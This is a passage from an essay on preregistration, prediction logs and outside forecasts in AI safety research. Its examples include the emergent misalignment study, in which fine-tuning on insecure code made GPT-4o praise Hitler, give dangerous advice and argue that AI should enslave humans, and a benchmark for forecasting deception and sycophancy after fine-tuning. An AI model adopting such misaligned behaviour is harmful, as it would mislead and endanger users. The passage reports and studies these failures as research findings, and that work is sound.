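The team had found eleven channels that seemed to track the cheese. To check, it replaced their activations with those from another maze. If the channels recorded only the cheese's location, the swap should barely affect the mouse's moves when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and should affect them a lot when it was not. In March, the team found that the swap changed the probabilities of the mouse's moves by an average of 0.88% when the cheese was in the same place and 1.26% when it was in a different place. Turner thought the results were a bit weaker than the hypothesis implied.

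In October, Mini and colleagues emphasized a different measure, how often the mouse's most likely move at the decision square changed. The figures were now 11% and 40%, a much clearer contrast, and the March figures were in an appendix. The new measure is sensible because a small average can hide a large change at the decision square, a possibility the team had raised in March. But the team adopted it after the first measure had given disappointing results. A registration would have made one of the two measures the primary outcome, whereas a prediction that moving the cheese would make a difference is correct on either.

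For much of the project, this freedom did little harm. A single edit visibly sends the mouse across a maze, which is convincing without a p-value. But the effect of straight-line distance is so small that it appears in some datasets and not others, and predicting it in advance did not make the regression more reliable.

### Keeping a prediction log

A prediction log can be a plain text file with dated entries. The best time to add an entry is just before starting a run, the last moment when the researcher doesn't know the result. People forget to do this, as Turner did with channel 55, so it helps if the launch script prompts for a one-line prediction first.

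Three to five predictions per experiment are probably enough. Some of Turner's readers answered only a few of the 45 items, and a researcher who has to fill in a long form before every run will soon stop filling it in. The most useful predictions are those whose results would change what the researcher does next.

Probabilities suit yes-or-no questions. For quantities, a range is better, such as one the researcher thinks has an 80% chance of containing the true value. If the maze team had written down a range for how much the replaced activations would change the mouse's moves, it could have checked whether the results fell within that range, rather than judging them "a bit weaker" than expected.

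A reader of the questionnaire suggested adding conditional predictions, which state what the researcher expects if an assumption holds and if it doesn't. The reader warned that without them, people can explain away a failed prediction and keep the assumptions they are most attached to. The team that planned to test whether fine-tuning on highly rated replies makes a model sycophantic could log the following.

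| Prediction | Credence | How to resolve it |
|---|---|---|
| The fine-tuning increases sycophancy | 90% | True if the average rate over its five runs is above the comparison arm's average |
| The increase is at least 10 percentage points | 40% | True if the difference between the two averages is 10 points or more |
| The increase is between 1 and 16 points | 80% | True if the difference falls within that range |
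| If fewer than half the highly rated replies agree with the user, the increase is below 5 points | 75% | A colleague checks 100 replies before training. Void if half or more agree |

People can be candid more easily in a private log because they don't have to worry about looking foolish, but they can later mention only the predictions that came true. Turner asked readers to post their answers publicly before looking at anyone else's, and said that a wrong prediction should not count against someone more than making none. That is a good attitude for a research group. Researchers who want privacy during the project can have an outside service timestamp the file, as they would a plan, and release all of it with the results. Turner's missing retrospective is a reason not to leave the answers for a later post.

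The log is of little use unless someone reviews it. Where possible, a colleague should judge whether each prediction came true, since the person who made it will tend to read ambiguous results generously. Every few months, the researcher can group the predictions by credence and check whether about 70% of those given 70% came true. The check needs many predictions, because someone whose credences are perfectly accurate will still get five or fewer right out of ten such predictions about 15% of the time. The large misses may be more instructive than the average, because each one shows something specific the researcher had misunderstood.

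### What a correct prediction proves about a theory

A successful prediction supports a theory only to the extent that rival theories made the result less likely. In Bayesian terms, the result multiplies the odds on the theory by

P(result | theory) / P(result | rival)

Suppose straight-line distance had an 80% chance of mattering under shard theory and a 20% chance under a rival theory. Finding the effect would then multiply the odds of shard theory over that rival by four. If the chance under the rival were 70%, the odds would hardly change.

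The result does count against the view Turner used for comparison, that the network cares only about how soon it gets a reward. But one reader of the questionnaire also guessed that straight-line distance would matter, without appealing to shard theory. The network is convolutional, so it processes an image in small neighbouring patches, and the reader expected it to learn to go to nearby cheese. The reader had talked to the team about its results, so the guess was not entirely independent, but it still shows that someone could get the same prediction from the network's design. Fabien Roger had a similar objection to shard theory in general, suspecting that dividing a system's values into shards predicts nothing more than saying that a neural network represents those values.

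Some theorists doubt that advance predictions are the right test. In a written conversation about advanced AI, Eliezer Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Richard Ngo discussed expected utility theory, which describes rational agents as weighing outcomes by their probability and value. Yudkowsky relies on the theory in arguing that powerful AI will be dangerous. Ngo asked whether its predictive successes in economics were important evidence for it. Yudkowsky thought the Apollo space programme was much deeper evidence, and said that people come to understand the theory by working through dozens of examples of agents who lose money by violating it. Ngo worried that an idea that makes no definite predictions may be only a suggestive metaphor, and asking for predictions, like asking for a bet, is a way to find out whether it is.

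Yudkowsky and Ngo also disagreed about a forecast. Yudkowsky had written years earlier about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system becomes far more capable by repeatedly improving itself. Deep learning then produced powerful systems in a more ordinary way, using large amounts of computing power. Yudkowsky said that the old argument was still right about its subject, but that other things had happened first. Ngo replied that the argument had relied on the unstated premise that nothing else would make it less relevant. Yudkowsky accepted this and agreed that people should state such premises, but also thought Ngo had misunderstood what the argument claimed. A dated conditional prediction might have prevented both disputes.

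Another argument is that people who are confident in a theory learn little from experiments whose results it easily predicts. Someone who gave a result a 97% chance has almost no reason to change their mind when it happens. Colleagues who find the result impressive may have been less sure of it beforehand. Results that the confident person can't predict may not interest them either, if they think today's systems differ too much from the advanced AI they worry about.

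This is a fair account of what the confident person learns, but other people can't see whether the confidence is justified. The theorist can write down a probability in a minute, which gives them a record to check. If the theorist writes down 97% and the result fails to appear, the Brier score is 0.94, and a few failures like that would be hard to explain away. A long run of successes would be evidence of a reliable method, much as with Maher's coin-flip predictor, provided the failures were recorded too.

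Critics also reply that people who call a result obvious have rarely said so beforehand. One machine learning researcher cited the question of whether larger models cope better or worse with unfamiliar kinds of data. Many people in the field would have predicted each answer, and the researcher had predicted the wrong one. In Turner's questionnaire, readers' credences that the maze network had a single goal ranged from 0.5% to 80%, so whatever the team had found, someone could have claimed to have known it all along. These examples don't answer the objection that a surprising result may still provide no evidence about more advanced AI.

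Without such records, it is hard to judge whether a theory has done well. On the Effective Altruism Forum, freedomandutility (2024), in *What predictions from theoretical AI Safety research have been confirmed*, asked for examples that might persuade a sceptic. The replies included the claims that people would choose to let an AI "out of the box" and that AIs are "really weird". The evidence offered for the second claim, when someone asked, was conversations with models that had not had the usual training on human feedback. Safety researchers may well have expected these things years earlier, but the replies included almost no dates and no rule for what would have counted as a failure.

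Even exploratory work can do better, as the researchers behind *Natural Ungrokking* did by naming in advance the results that would refute their predictions.

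## Asking other people to forecast the result

A team that wants to know what other researchers expect has to ask them before they learn the result. The team's own prediction log records only what the team expected, and other researchers are the ones who will call the result surprising, obvious or dull.

Outside forecasts matter most for null results. Suppose the team studying sycophancy predicted a difference of ten percentage points between its two arms but finds a difference of one, with a confidence interval that excludes ten. If thirty outside researchers had forecast a median increase of twelve points, they learn that they misunderstood something about fine-tuning. If they had forecast no change, the result only confirms what they already thought. Without the forecasts, a reviewer can't tell these cases apart and may find the paper uninteresting either way.

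In 2019 the economists Stefano DellaVigna, Devin Pope and Eva Vivalt argued in *Science* that researchers should routinely collect forecasts of their results. They wanted to counter hindsight bias, make null results easier to publish, and help researchers choose which experiments to run. On the Social Science Prediction Platform, which grew out of their proposal, researchers describe a study's design and ask people to predict its results in the units the study will report. AI safety researchers have also collected forecasts, though less formally, and three of their studies show what forecasts can add.

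### A survey that hid the real findings

In February 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and their colleagues reported a strange result, which they called emergent misalignment. They had fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's strongest models, on 6,000 coding examples in which the code had security holes the user had not asked for. When asked about subjects unrelated to code, the model sometimes praised Hitler, gave dangerous advice or argued that AI should enslave humans.

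The researchers could not have preregistered this finding because they came across it by accident. According to Betley, they had trained the models for an earlier project on whether language models can describe their own behaviour. The models rated themselves as poorly aligned with human values, so the researchers checked whether this was true. They already knew the result by the time they could ask other people to forecast it.

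Before publishing, Owain Evans's team gave other researchers a long list of possible experimental results and asked how surprising each would be. The list mixed the real findings with plausible alternatives. In 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans calls this "a little survey" and says the respondents did not know the team had a surprising result. He reports that they found the real findings highly surprising, especially the mentions of Hitler and the hostility to humans.

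The long list was a good idea because it made the actual result much harder to guess. Someone asked only whether training a model on insecure code would make it praise Hitler can guess that something of the sort has happened. The other items on the list also provide a comparison, since some people call almost everything surprising.

Within days, several people responded to the paper by saying that the result was to be expected. Evans could cite the survey, in which researchers who had not seen the result did not expect it. One commenter said he had predicted the result and was surprised anyway. He had predicted that changing some of a model's preferences would unpredictably disturb others, which was correct but would have fitted many other results equally well.

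The survey is still weak evidence. Evans gave no figures in the announcement or the interview, so outsiders don't know how many people answered, how the team chose them, or how their ratings of the real findings compared with their ratings of the alternatives. The respondents rated surprise instead of giving probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score. "Highly surprising" might mean a 1% chance to one person and 20% to another. The team also wrote the alternatives, and its choice of alternatives could have made the real findings look stranger or more ordinary than they were.

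Those missing details would have helped in a later argument. In the reviews that *Nature* published with Betley's *Training LLMs on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, two referees disagreed about how surprising the result was. One called it "very surprising", while the other thought it followed from a 2024 discovery that a single direction in a model's activations controls whether it refuses harmful requests. On that view, narrow training could easily switch off refusal everywhere. Betley's team replied that failing to refuse a harmful request is different from giving a harmful answer to an innocent one, and that models trained only to stop refusing had behaved quite differently in the team's tests.

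The reply is convincing, but the survey could have tested the referee's claim more directly. If the 2024 discovery made emergent misalignment predictable, people who knew about that discovery should have been less surprised. The team would only have needed to ask respondents whether they had read the earlier paper.

The study also included some preregistration to address cherry-picking, whereas the survey addressed hindsight. Betley's team had used eight main questions to measure misalignment, and readers might have suspected it of picking the eight with the most alarming answers, so it also tested the models on 48 preregistered questions. A referee pointed out that misalignment was much rarer on these, at around 3% or less for every model except GPT-4o. Betley answered that the preregistered questions were there to show that the effect was not limited to the original eight, and that a newer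 model, GPT-4.1, gave far more misaligned answers to them.

A better survey would also have asked about the control experiments. Misalignment mostly disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, even though the code was the same. Evans argued that a good theory should explain most of the paper's findings, not just the headline result. Someone who thinks any training on bad code damages a model might forecast the headline result correctly but would get this control wrong.

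### Programmers who expected AI to save them time

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, made forecasting part of a randomised trial. They worked with METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities. Sixteen programmers supplied 246 real tasks from open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The tasks took two hours on average. For each task, the programmers forecast how long it would take with and without AI, and then a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI tools.

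The developers expected AI to reduce their working time by 24%, but it increased that time by 19% (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). After the study, they still believed AI had saved them 20% of their time.

Becker and colleagues also asked 34 economists and 54 machine learning experts to predict the result. On average, the economists predicted that AI would reduce the time taken by 39%, and the machine learning experts predicted 38%. Becker and colleagues suggest that AI helped so little partly because the developers knew their projects very well and the projects were large and complicated. The forecasts show that the result was not obvious in advance, even to experts who had read detailed information about the design and the projects, though this explanation can make it seem obvious in hindsight.

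The developers' forecasts had a second use. Although they were wrong about AI, they were fairly good at telling long tasks from short ones, with a correlation of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times. Becker and colleagues could therefore use the forecasts to adjust for the difficulty of each task:

log T = α + β·A + δ·log F

Here T is the time a task took, A is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not, and F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI. The estimated effect of AI is e^β − 1. By chance, the coin flips put slightly harder tasks in the AI group, where the average forecast was 116 minutes, compared with 106 in the other group. Without adjusting for F, tasks in the AI group took 34% longer, rather than 19%. The adjustment is fair because the developers made their forecasts before they knew which group each task would be in.

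The choice of regression also changed the estimate considerably, so a registered analysis plan would help here. Becker and colleagues do not mention a preregistration in their methods section, so readers can't tell whether they chose this regression before seeing the data. They did define every task before assigning it, and all the alternative methods they tried also showed a slowdown. The direction of the result therefore seems secure, but its exact size is less so. Their search for causes of the slowdown was exploratory. They examined 20 possible explanations, found evidence for five, and warned that they had too little data to rely on any single comparison.

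METR measured the slowdown with the tools of early 2025 and soon tried to update the result. It began a larger experiment in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, and announced the following February that the results were unreliable (METR, 2026). More developers than before refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI.

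METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off more people. Some developers now ran several AI agents at once, so they struggled to say how long any one task had taken. In the raw data, tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning developers (95% confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the new ones (15% less to 9% more). METR thought the real saving was probably larger, because the missing people and tasks were those that stood to gain most from AI.

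METR measured the developers' optimism in the first trial and could compare it with the outcome. In the second trial, that optimism affected which developers took part and which tasks they submitted. Preregistering the analysis would not have fixed this, because random assignment happened after the developers had made those choices. Anyone who had forecast the second result would have had no reliable result to score the forecast against. METR is now considering shorter experiments, higher pay and fixed tasks that everyone must complete.

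### A trial with a named primary outcome

A forecast is easier to make and to score when the experimenters have already said which number will be their main result. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had done this for *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Their nonprofit, Active Site, tested whether language models help beginners with laboratory work. It recruited 153 people with little experience and gave 76 of them access to the internet alone, while the other 77 could also use the leading models of mid-2025. Both groups worked for eight weeks, and the staff who judged their results did not know which group each person was in.

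Hong and colleagues registered the trial on AsPredicted before the participants started work. The primary outcome was the share of each group that completed all three core tasks. They also registered the times at which they would take random numbers from a public US government service, so that nobody could try several ways of dividing up the participants and keep a convenient one.

They registered the full statistical plan later, while the trial was under way. So few people were succeeding that they replaced the test they had first named, which relies on large numbers, with Fisher's exact test. After the participants had finished, they also lowered the success threshold for one task because the original had been unrealistic. Such changes would normally be worrying, but the researchers disclosed both and were still blinded when they made them. They could see how many people had succeeded but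 not which group those people were in, so they could not have known which group a change would favour.

Four of the 77 people with access to language models completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The p-value was 0.759, so the trial gave no evidence that the models helped.

However, the group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks. On one core task, 68.8% of that group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the group without models, a difference that just missed significance (P = 0.059). Among participants who attended nearly every session, the success rates on that task were 79.7% and 62.5% (P = 0.025). When Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 steps, the group with models was ahead on 21. After seeing the results, they also built a statistical model that pooled all the tasks. It estimated that access to language models made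 success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

Without a registered primary outcome, a team could have built its paper around any of these. It could have used the title "Language models help novices at 21 of 22 steps", which would have been misleading because the steps are not separate tests. A participant who reaches the fourth step of a task has already passed the first three, so a few capable people can put their group ahead at every step. If the steps were independent, a lead on at least 21 of them would happen by luck only about once in 180,000 trials, but that figure does not apply here because they are not.

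Hong and colleagues put the primary outcome first in their abstract and labelled the pooled analysis as post hoc. Active Site's summary for general readers, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, also first reports no significant advantage and then describes a positive trend.

Hong and colleagues do not always keep to this discipline. In their discussion, they write that access to models "did improve" performance on the core task, although the p-value was 0.059. The group with models also finished that task about six days sooner, which gives the claim some further support, but they had not corrected for testing several outcomes. The public summary gives a range of 0.69 to 2.4 for the effect of the models on the average novice, which matches the post hoc statistical model's estimate for the core tasks. The registered comparison gives a much wider range, from 0.24 to 2.62.

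### What so few successes can show

Based on pilot work, Hong and colleagues had assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the group with models would complete the core tasks. At those rates, 75 people per group would give them a 90% chance of detecting the difference. The whole trial had only nine successes, far fewer than those rates implied, and Active Site acknowledged that one or two lucky participants could change the result.

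Hong and colleagues later calculated how likely the trial was to detect a benefit, given the internet group's actual success rate. If the models had doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have found a significant effect only 36% of the time. If they had tripled the odds, raising the rate to about 17%, it would have found one 73% of the time. Registering the outcome kept the researchers from overstating the benefit, but nine successes were too few to show whether there was a modest one.

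The forecasts help show what the trial established. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran before the results were in. The institute asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the success rate in each group. The last column below is the second rate divided by the first.

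| Source | Internet only | With language models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active Site's planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.1 |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The median forecaster expected 27% of the group with models to succeed. A standard 95% interval around the actual 5.2% runs from about 2% to 13%, so the trial clearly contradicts that forecast. But the forecasters also expected models to make success about 2.3 times as likely, which is within the trial's interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The trial shows that very few beginners could complete these tasks in eight weeks even with the best models of the time, but it doesn't show whether the models doubled a small chance of success.

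Parry and colleagues report that the superforecasters were the most accurate group and the virologists the least. That ranking holds for the success rates but not for the ratio. The virologists' medians imply the smallest effect, which was the closest to the result, though a ratio of two medians is only a rough guide to what individual virologists believed. Parry and colleagues also warn that the groups were small. None of their comparisons between groups was statistically significant, and all the forecasts were about a single trial.

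The forecasts would have been even more useful a few months earlier, but Active Site contacted the institute in August 2025, the last month of the trial, when it was too late to recruit more people. Under the same power calculation, planning for the median forecast of 12% against 27% would have required about 118 people per group instead of 75. Planning for the superforecasters' figures would have required about 280. Even the forecasters overestimated the effect. Hong and colleagues connect this with DellaVigna and Vivalt's review of 100 social science projects, in which forecasters also overestimated effects on average. A team that asks for forecasts before recruiting should probably plan for an effect smaller than the median forecast.

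The institute also asked how the result would affect forecasts of something people care about more, the chance of a very large human-caused disease outbreak in 2028. The median forecast was 0.3% before the result came out. Of the 65 forecasters who answered a second survey after learning the result, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%. The institute also asked them to imagine a repeat with newer models in which 25% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 5% of the other group. Their median estimate for that case rose to 0.7%. Answers about imagined results record in advance how much such a result ought to change people's minds, which makes an unwelcome one harder to dismiss later.

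### Asking models instead of people

A language model can answer thousands of forecasting questions, far more than experts have time for. Soon after the emergent misalignment paper appeared, a blogger asked Anthropic's Claude 3.7 to predict the results of experiments that Betley's team had not yet run. Claude gave an 85% chance that the effect would also appear in a base model, which has not been trained to act as an assistant. The team later reported that it did, but a referee objected that the test looked too much like the training examples, so it is not entirely clear whether the forecast was right.

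*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea with AlignmentForecastBench, a set of more than 5,000 questions built from 17 models, 32 training datasets and 16 failure modes such as deception and sycophancy. Each question asks whether fine-tuning a particular model on a particular dataset will make one of the failures more common. Chen and colleagues had already trained the models, so they knew the answers.

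To determine those answers, they wrote 200 multiple-choice questions for each failure mode, each with one misaligned option, and had each model answer every question 20 times. A failure counted as "emerged" if the fine-tuned model chose the misaligned option significantly more often than the original model did, and by a wider margin than harmless fine-tuning would produce. For the final test, they held back the five most capable models and some of the datasets, to imitate forecasting a stronger model's behaviour from experience with weaker ones.

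Leading models did badly when simply asked for a probability. Chen and colleagues scored their forecasts by AUROC, the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen case where the failure emerged than to one where it did not. Guessing scores 0.5. The 17 models tested as forecasters scored between 0.48 and 0.65. Models predicting the effects of their own fine-tuning scored 0.448.

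Chen and colleagues did better by splitting up the problem. One model reads the training data and reports any harmful patterns. Another rates how consistently the data push towards the failure in question, and the highest such rating across all failure modes serves as a measure of how broadly harmful the data are. A logistic regression combines these two ratings with how often that failure emerged in earlier experiments and how often the target model made the mistake before training. This system reached an AUROC of 0.801 and a Brier score of 0.134. Failures emerged in about 22% of the test cases, so the Brier score is moderately better than the roughly 0.17 that comes from predicting 22% every time.

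When the researchers gave the same four pieces of information to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and let it combine them, it ranked the datasets by risk almost as well (0.785). But its probability estimates were poorly calibrated, and its Brier score of 0.206 was worse than the score from always answering 22%.

### Can a predictable experiment be skipped?

If a forecaster can predict the result, running the experiment may seem wasteful. Whether it is depends on the cost of being wrong. Suppose that testing a model costs c and that missing a failure would cost L. If the chance of a failure is p, skipping the test makes sense only when

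p × L < c

If missing a failure would be a hundred times as bad as running the test, the developer should skip the test only when the chance of a failure is below 1%. The forecasts from Chen and colleagues' system differ from the observed rates by about five percentage points on average. That error is small for such a system, but too large to distinguish a 1% risk from a 4% one.

The system's accuracy supports the same conclusion, that a developer could reasonably use it to decide which runs to examine first, but not which to skip. It was right 69.7% of the time on a test set with equal numbers of cases where the failure did and did not emerge. If it is right 70% of the time in both kinds of case, and failures emerge in 220 of 1,000 training runs, it would clear 612 runs as safe, and 66 of those (11%) would have the failure. Chen and colleagues likewise present forecasts as a complement to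 audits of the finished model.

They also tried using the system to remove harmful examples from training data. This usually reduced misalignment on their multiple-choice questions, but the benefit was unclear in open-ended conversations. The multiple-choice score is only a proxy for how the model will behave with users, so a correct forecast of the score may still be wrong about that behavior.

A more general reason to keep running experiments whose results seem certain is that forecasts can be wrong or incomplete. The 88 experts in METR's survey broadly agreed that AI would save a lot of time. If METR had cancelled the trial because of that agreement, the experts would not have learned that they were wrong. Chen and colleagues' system also learned from the results of earlier experiments. It can only forecast failures that somebody has listed, and in early 2025 nobody would have listed praise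 for Hitler as a likely effect of training on insecure code.

Another problem with benchmarks of this kind is that a model may have read about the result. *Can frontier models autocomplete safety research* describes one check, which is to ask models who wrote the papers they are being tested on. For a follow-up to the emergent misalignment paper, several models named four people from the original team but missed a distinctive newcomer. The models had probably recognised the subject rather than the paper. It is safer to collect a model's forecasts before the experiment, as with people.

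### Getting forecasts that are worth having

People may guess that researchers only run surveys about surprising results. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance of a strange result, and believes that researchers survey their colleagues about 80% of strange results but only 20% of ordinary ones. Just from receiving the survey, the forecaster should raise that 10% to

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 31%

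Forecasters' answers now partly reflect their beliefs about the organiser. Hiding the real findings in a list, as Evans's team did, reduces this problem. Asking before anyone knows the result removes it, provided the researchers still include the survey in the paper if the result turns out to be ordinary.

With only 17 virologists, a few unusual answers can shift the median. Recruiting more people fixes that, but they are all still predicting one result. The 88 experts in METR's survey probably made the same mistake for the same reasons, so their answers are closer to one failed prediction than to 88 independent ones. To learn whether economists or programmers forecast better in general, an organiser would have to ask the same people about many experiments.

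The wording of the question and the choice of quantity need as much care as in any other prediction. METR asked its experts for the time without AI divided by the time with it, then converted the answers into a percentage change in time. Asking for the percentage change directly can produce a different forecast from someone who is unsure. For example, a forecaster might think AI is equally likely to have no effect or to halve the time. The ratio METR asked for would then be 1 or 2, with an average of 1.5, which converts to 33% less time. If METR had asked for the percentage reduction directly, the same forecaster would have averaged 0% and 50% and answered 25%.

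Payment can encourage people to think harder, but a badly designed rule rewards the wrong answer. METR offered most experts

max(0, $50 × (1 − (true answer − guess)²))

The correct ratio was about 0.84. Someone who predicted a 39% reduction in time, a ratio of 1.64, would have earned about $18, while someone who predicted no effect would have earned almost $49. Becker and colleagues admit that the rule is improper, meaning that an honest answer does not always earn the most. Because nobody can earn less than zero, a wildly wrong forecast may earn no less than a fairly wrong one, so a forecaster may do best by ignoring unlikely but extreme possibilities. They chose the rule because it was simple, and the flaw probably made little difference with so little money at stake.

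The sycophancy team could avoid most of these problems with a short survey. After registering its plan but before training any models, it would send the plan to about thirty researchers, including some outside its own circle. It would ask them for the sycophancy rate they expect in each arm and a range they are 80% sure will contain the difference between arms. It would also ask whether they had seen similar experiments, to check whether familiarity improved the forecasts. If the forecasts of the difference had a standard deviation of ten points, the median of thirty would have a standard error of a little over two points, which is precise enough to show whether the field expected a large effect. If most respondents expected no effect, the team would learn this before paying for ten training runs. It would publish every answer, without names, next to the result.

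## Reporting what happened to the plan and the predictions

After the sycophancy team has registered its plan and collected forecasts, something will probably go wrong when it runs the experiment. Psychologists who preregister usually depart from their plans and seldom disclose every change. Disclosing the changes solves most of the problem, because a reader who knows what changed, and what the team knew when it made each change, can decide how far to trust the result.

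### When the plan cannot be followed

In 2024 Daniel Lakens, who defends preregistration as a way to judge how severe a test was, published guidance on when to deviate from a plan. Lakens argues that some deviations make a test less severe, but others make it more severe or its conclusions more valid. The guidance covers five situations, each with a counterpart in experiments on language models. The last involves an auxiliary hypothesis, something that must be true for the experiment to test the main hypothesis.

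| Situation | Example | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Unforeseen event | A company withdraws the model halfway through | Run the whole test on the registered backup, and report the partial results separately |
| Error in the plan | The answer key is wrong for six questions | Correct the key before comparing the arms, and report both scores |
| Missing information | Nobody planned for replies that choose both options | Pick a rule without knowing which arm each reply came from |
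| False assumption | The grading model disagrees with people on a quarter of a checked sample | Regrade every stored reply with the backup grader |
| Failed auxiliary hypothesis | A prompt that worked in the pilot confuses the models in the main run | Call the main hypothesis untested, and register a new study |

A pilot can mislead if it differs from the main experiment in a detail that seemed harmless. For *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding*, the researcher wanted factual claims on which a language model had no strong leaning. With a bare question, 17 claims qualified, meaning the model would choose the correct answer roughly 40% to 60% of the time. With the full prompt, which added a persona and messages from other agents, the model's leanings on the same claims varied widely, and the average corresponded to choosing the correct answer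 about 72% of the time. The researcher had to recalibrate the claims for the main experiment using the full prompt.

### What to write down

The record of a deviation should cover what changed, when, whether anyone had seen results before the change, and what the original analysis would have shown. Researchers should ideally write it on the day of the change, because people forget the order of events.

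Suppose four of the sycophancy team's five runs on highly rated replies have sycophancy rates between 17% and 22%, but run 4 has a rate of 9%. A colleague discovers that the training script for run 4 loaded the randomly chosen replies by mistake. Under the plan, every finished run counts, however odd its score, so replacing run 4 is a deviation.

| Question | Entry in the paper |
|---|---|
| What changed? | The team retrained run 4 with the same seed and the correct file. |
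| When? | Two days after the tenth run finished. |
| Had anyone seen results? | Yes. The team looked for a fault because the score was low. It then checked the other nine runs for the same fault and found none. |
| What did the original analysis show? | A difference of 7.4 points between the arms (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 13.7). |
| What does the new analysis show? | A difference of 9.2 points (6.3 to 12.1). |
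| Does the conclusion change? | No. Both intervals lie above zero and include the predicted 10 points. |

Authors are most tempted to leave out the third entry. A team that checks only its disappointing runs will correct only the errors that hurt its hypothesis, so it should check all ten runs.

### A fairer test or an easier success

Replacing run 4 helped the team's hypothesis, but it also made the test fairer, because a run trained on the wrong data provides no evidence about the effect of the right data. If the team had dropped the run only because 9% looked too low, the estimate would have moved the same way and the test would have been worse. Readers therefore can't tell whether a change was fair from its direction. They learn more by asking whether the people making the change could tell which result it would favour, and whether they would have made it if it had gone against them.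 Active Site's researchers had a good answer to the first question because they lowered a success threshold without knowing which participants had used AI.

A change also makes success easier if it gives the team a second attempt, such as a new statistical test after the registered one missed significance. The team can report the new test if they place it next to the registered one and label it as chosen afterwards.

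In safety research, the convenient result is often a null result. If a developer hopes to show that a new model deceives users no more than the old one did, anything that adds noise helps, such as a careless grader or a smaller set of questions. Changes to the plan that would count as cautious in a psychology experiment can therefore make the developer's preferred result easier to get.

Other deviations are too small to affect any conclusion. *From Plato to Aristotle* planned to check that two versions of its code gave matching results. The results differed by less than one ten-trillionth, which technically failed the check. The researchers accepted the match after seeing the outcome and listed this as a deviation. Reporting it took one sentence and saved readers from having to guess what happened.

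### Comparing stated confidences with outcomes

Predictions are more informative if researchers attach probabilities to them, as one team did in a 2026 study of model merging. Merging combines several fine-tuned copies of a model by adding up the changes that fine-tuning made to each. These changes can interfere, and researchers often measure the interference inside a merged model to explain why it performs badly. The team tested whether such measurements support that explanation.

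The team first froze its plan on 2 August 2026 and kept every version from 1.0 to 1.6. After the first results, it wrote version 1.5, which left the first verdict unchanged and set hypotheses and pass marks for the next experiments. The team released all the versions with its code, so readers can see what changed and in what order, although this doesn't by itself prove the dates.

The original study had fourteen predictions. Seven held, four failed and three "split", meaning the general claim was right but the predicted number was wrong.

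| Stated confidence | Held | Split | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "High" | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 70% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 65% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 55% | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 50% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 45% | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The ten numerical confidences average 60%, so the team should have expected about six successes. Five predictions held and one had a split result, which is close. But the team's confidence was hardly higher for the predictions that held (60% on average) than for those that failed (57.5%). Without the split result, the Brier score is 0.242, barely better than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Ten predictions are too few to judge anyone's forecasting, but they suggest that the team knew roughly how often it would be wrong and had little idea which predictions would fail. Confidences stated only as "high" can't be scored this way. In one such case, the team expected a share of 4% to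 8% and measured 12.6%.

One failed prediction led to a main finding of the study. When a question comes inside a standard instruction template, the interference in the merged model's output nearly disappears. The team gave a 60% chance that the interference inside the model would shrink as well, but it grew in all three sets of runs. The team recorded the failure and registered new predictions about the reversed pattern, which held. Without preregistration, readers could easily have assumed that the team expected the reversal.

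The team had put a 55% chance on the main measurement being a real signal rather than rounding error in the computer's arithmetic, but a registered check showed that it was mostly rounding error. The reversal still appeared when the team repeated the calculation more precisely. The team disclosed the mistaken belief but left it out of the fourteen predictions because it concerned the instrument rather than an experiment. Including it would raise the Brier score to 0.248.

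Some of the later experiments were uninformative, and the team reported those too. It had planned to express the damage from merging as a share of the fine-tuned models' advantage over the original model, but there was no advantage. The fine-tuned model scored 0.917 on coding against the original's 0.958, and the two tied on mathematics. The team counted the prediction as failed and gave the raw scores. On a larger model, a ratio that had to be below 1.3 came out at 1.301, and the team also reported this as a failure.

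### Failures that an ordinary paper could have left out

A successful explanation is less impressive if the researcher found it while revising a failed one. *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* is about groups of 32 language-model agents that exchange messages and decide whether a claim is true. The researcher calculated from tests on single agents that a group could not settle on the wrong answer if each agent read, on average, fewer than 6.4 of its 31 possible sources.

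The prediction failed when tested in 1,414 group discussions. Even when 75% of the agents started with the correct answer, the correct side won only 28% to 45% of the time. The researcher traced the failure to the wording of the claims. The calculation had used the model's average leaning on one set of claims, but the model leaned less towards the correct answer on the claims in the group experiment. When the formula used the model's leaning on each claim instead, it reproduced the results with the same message weights.

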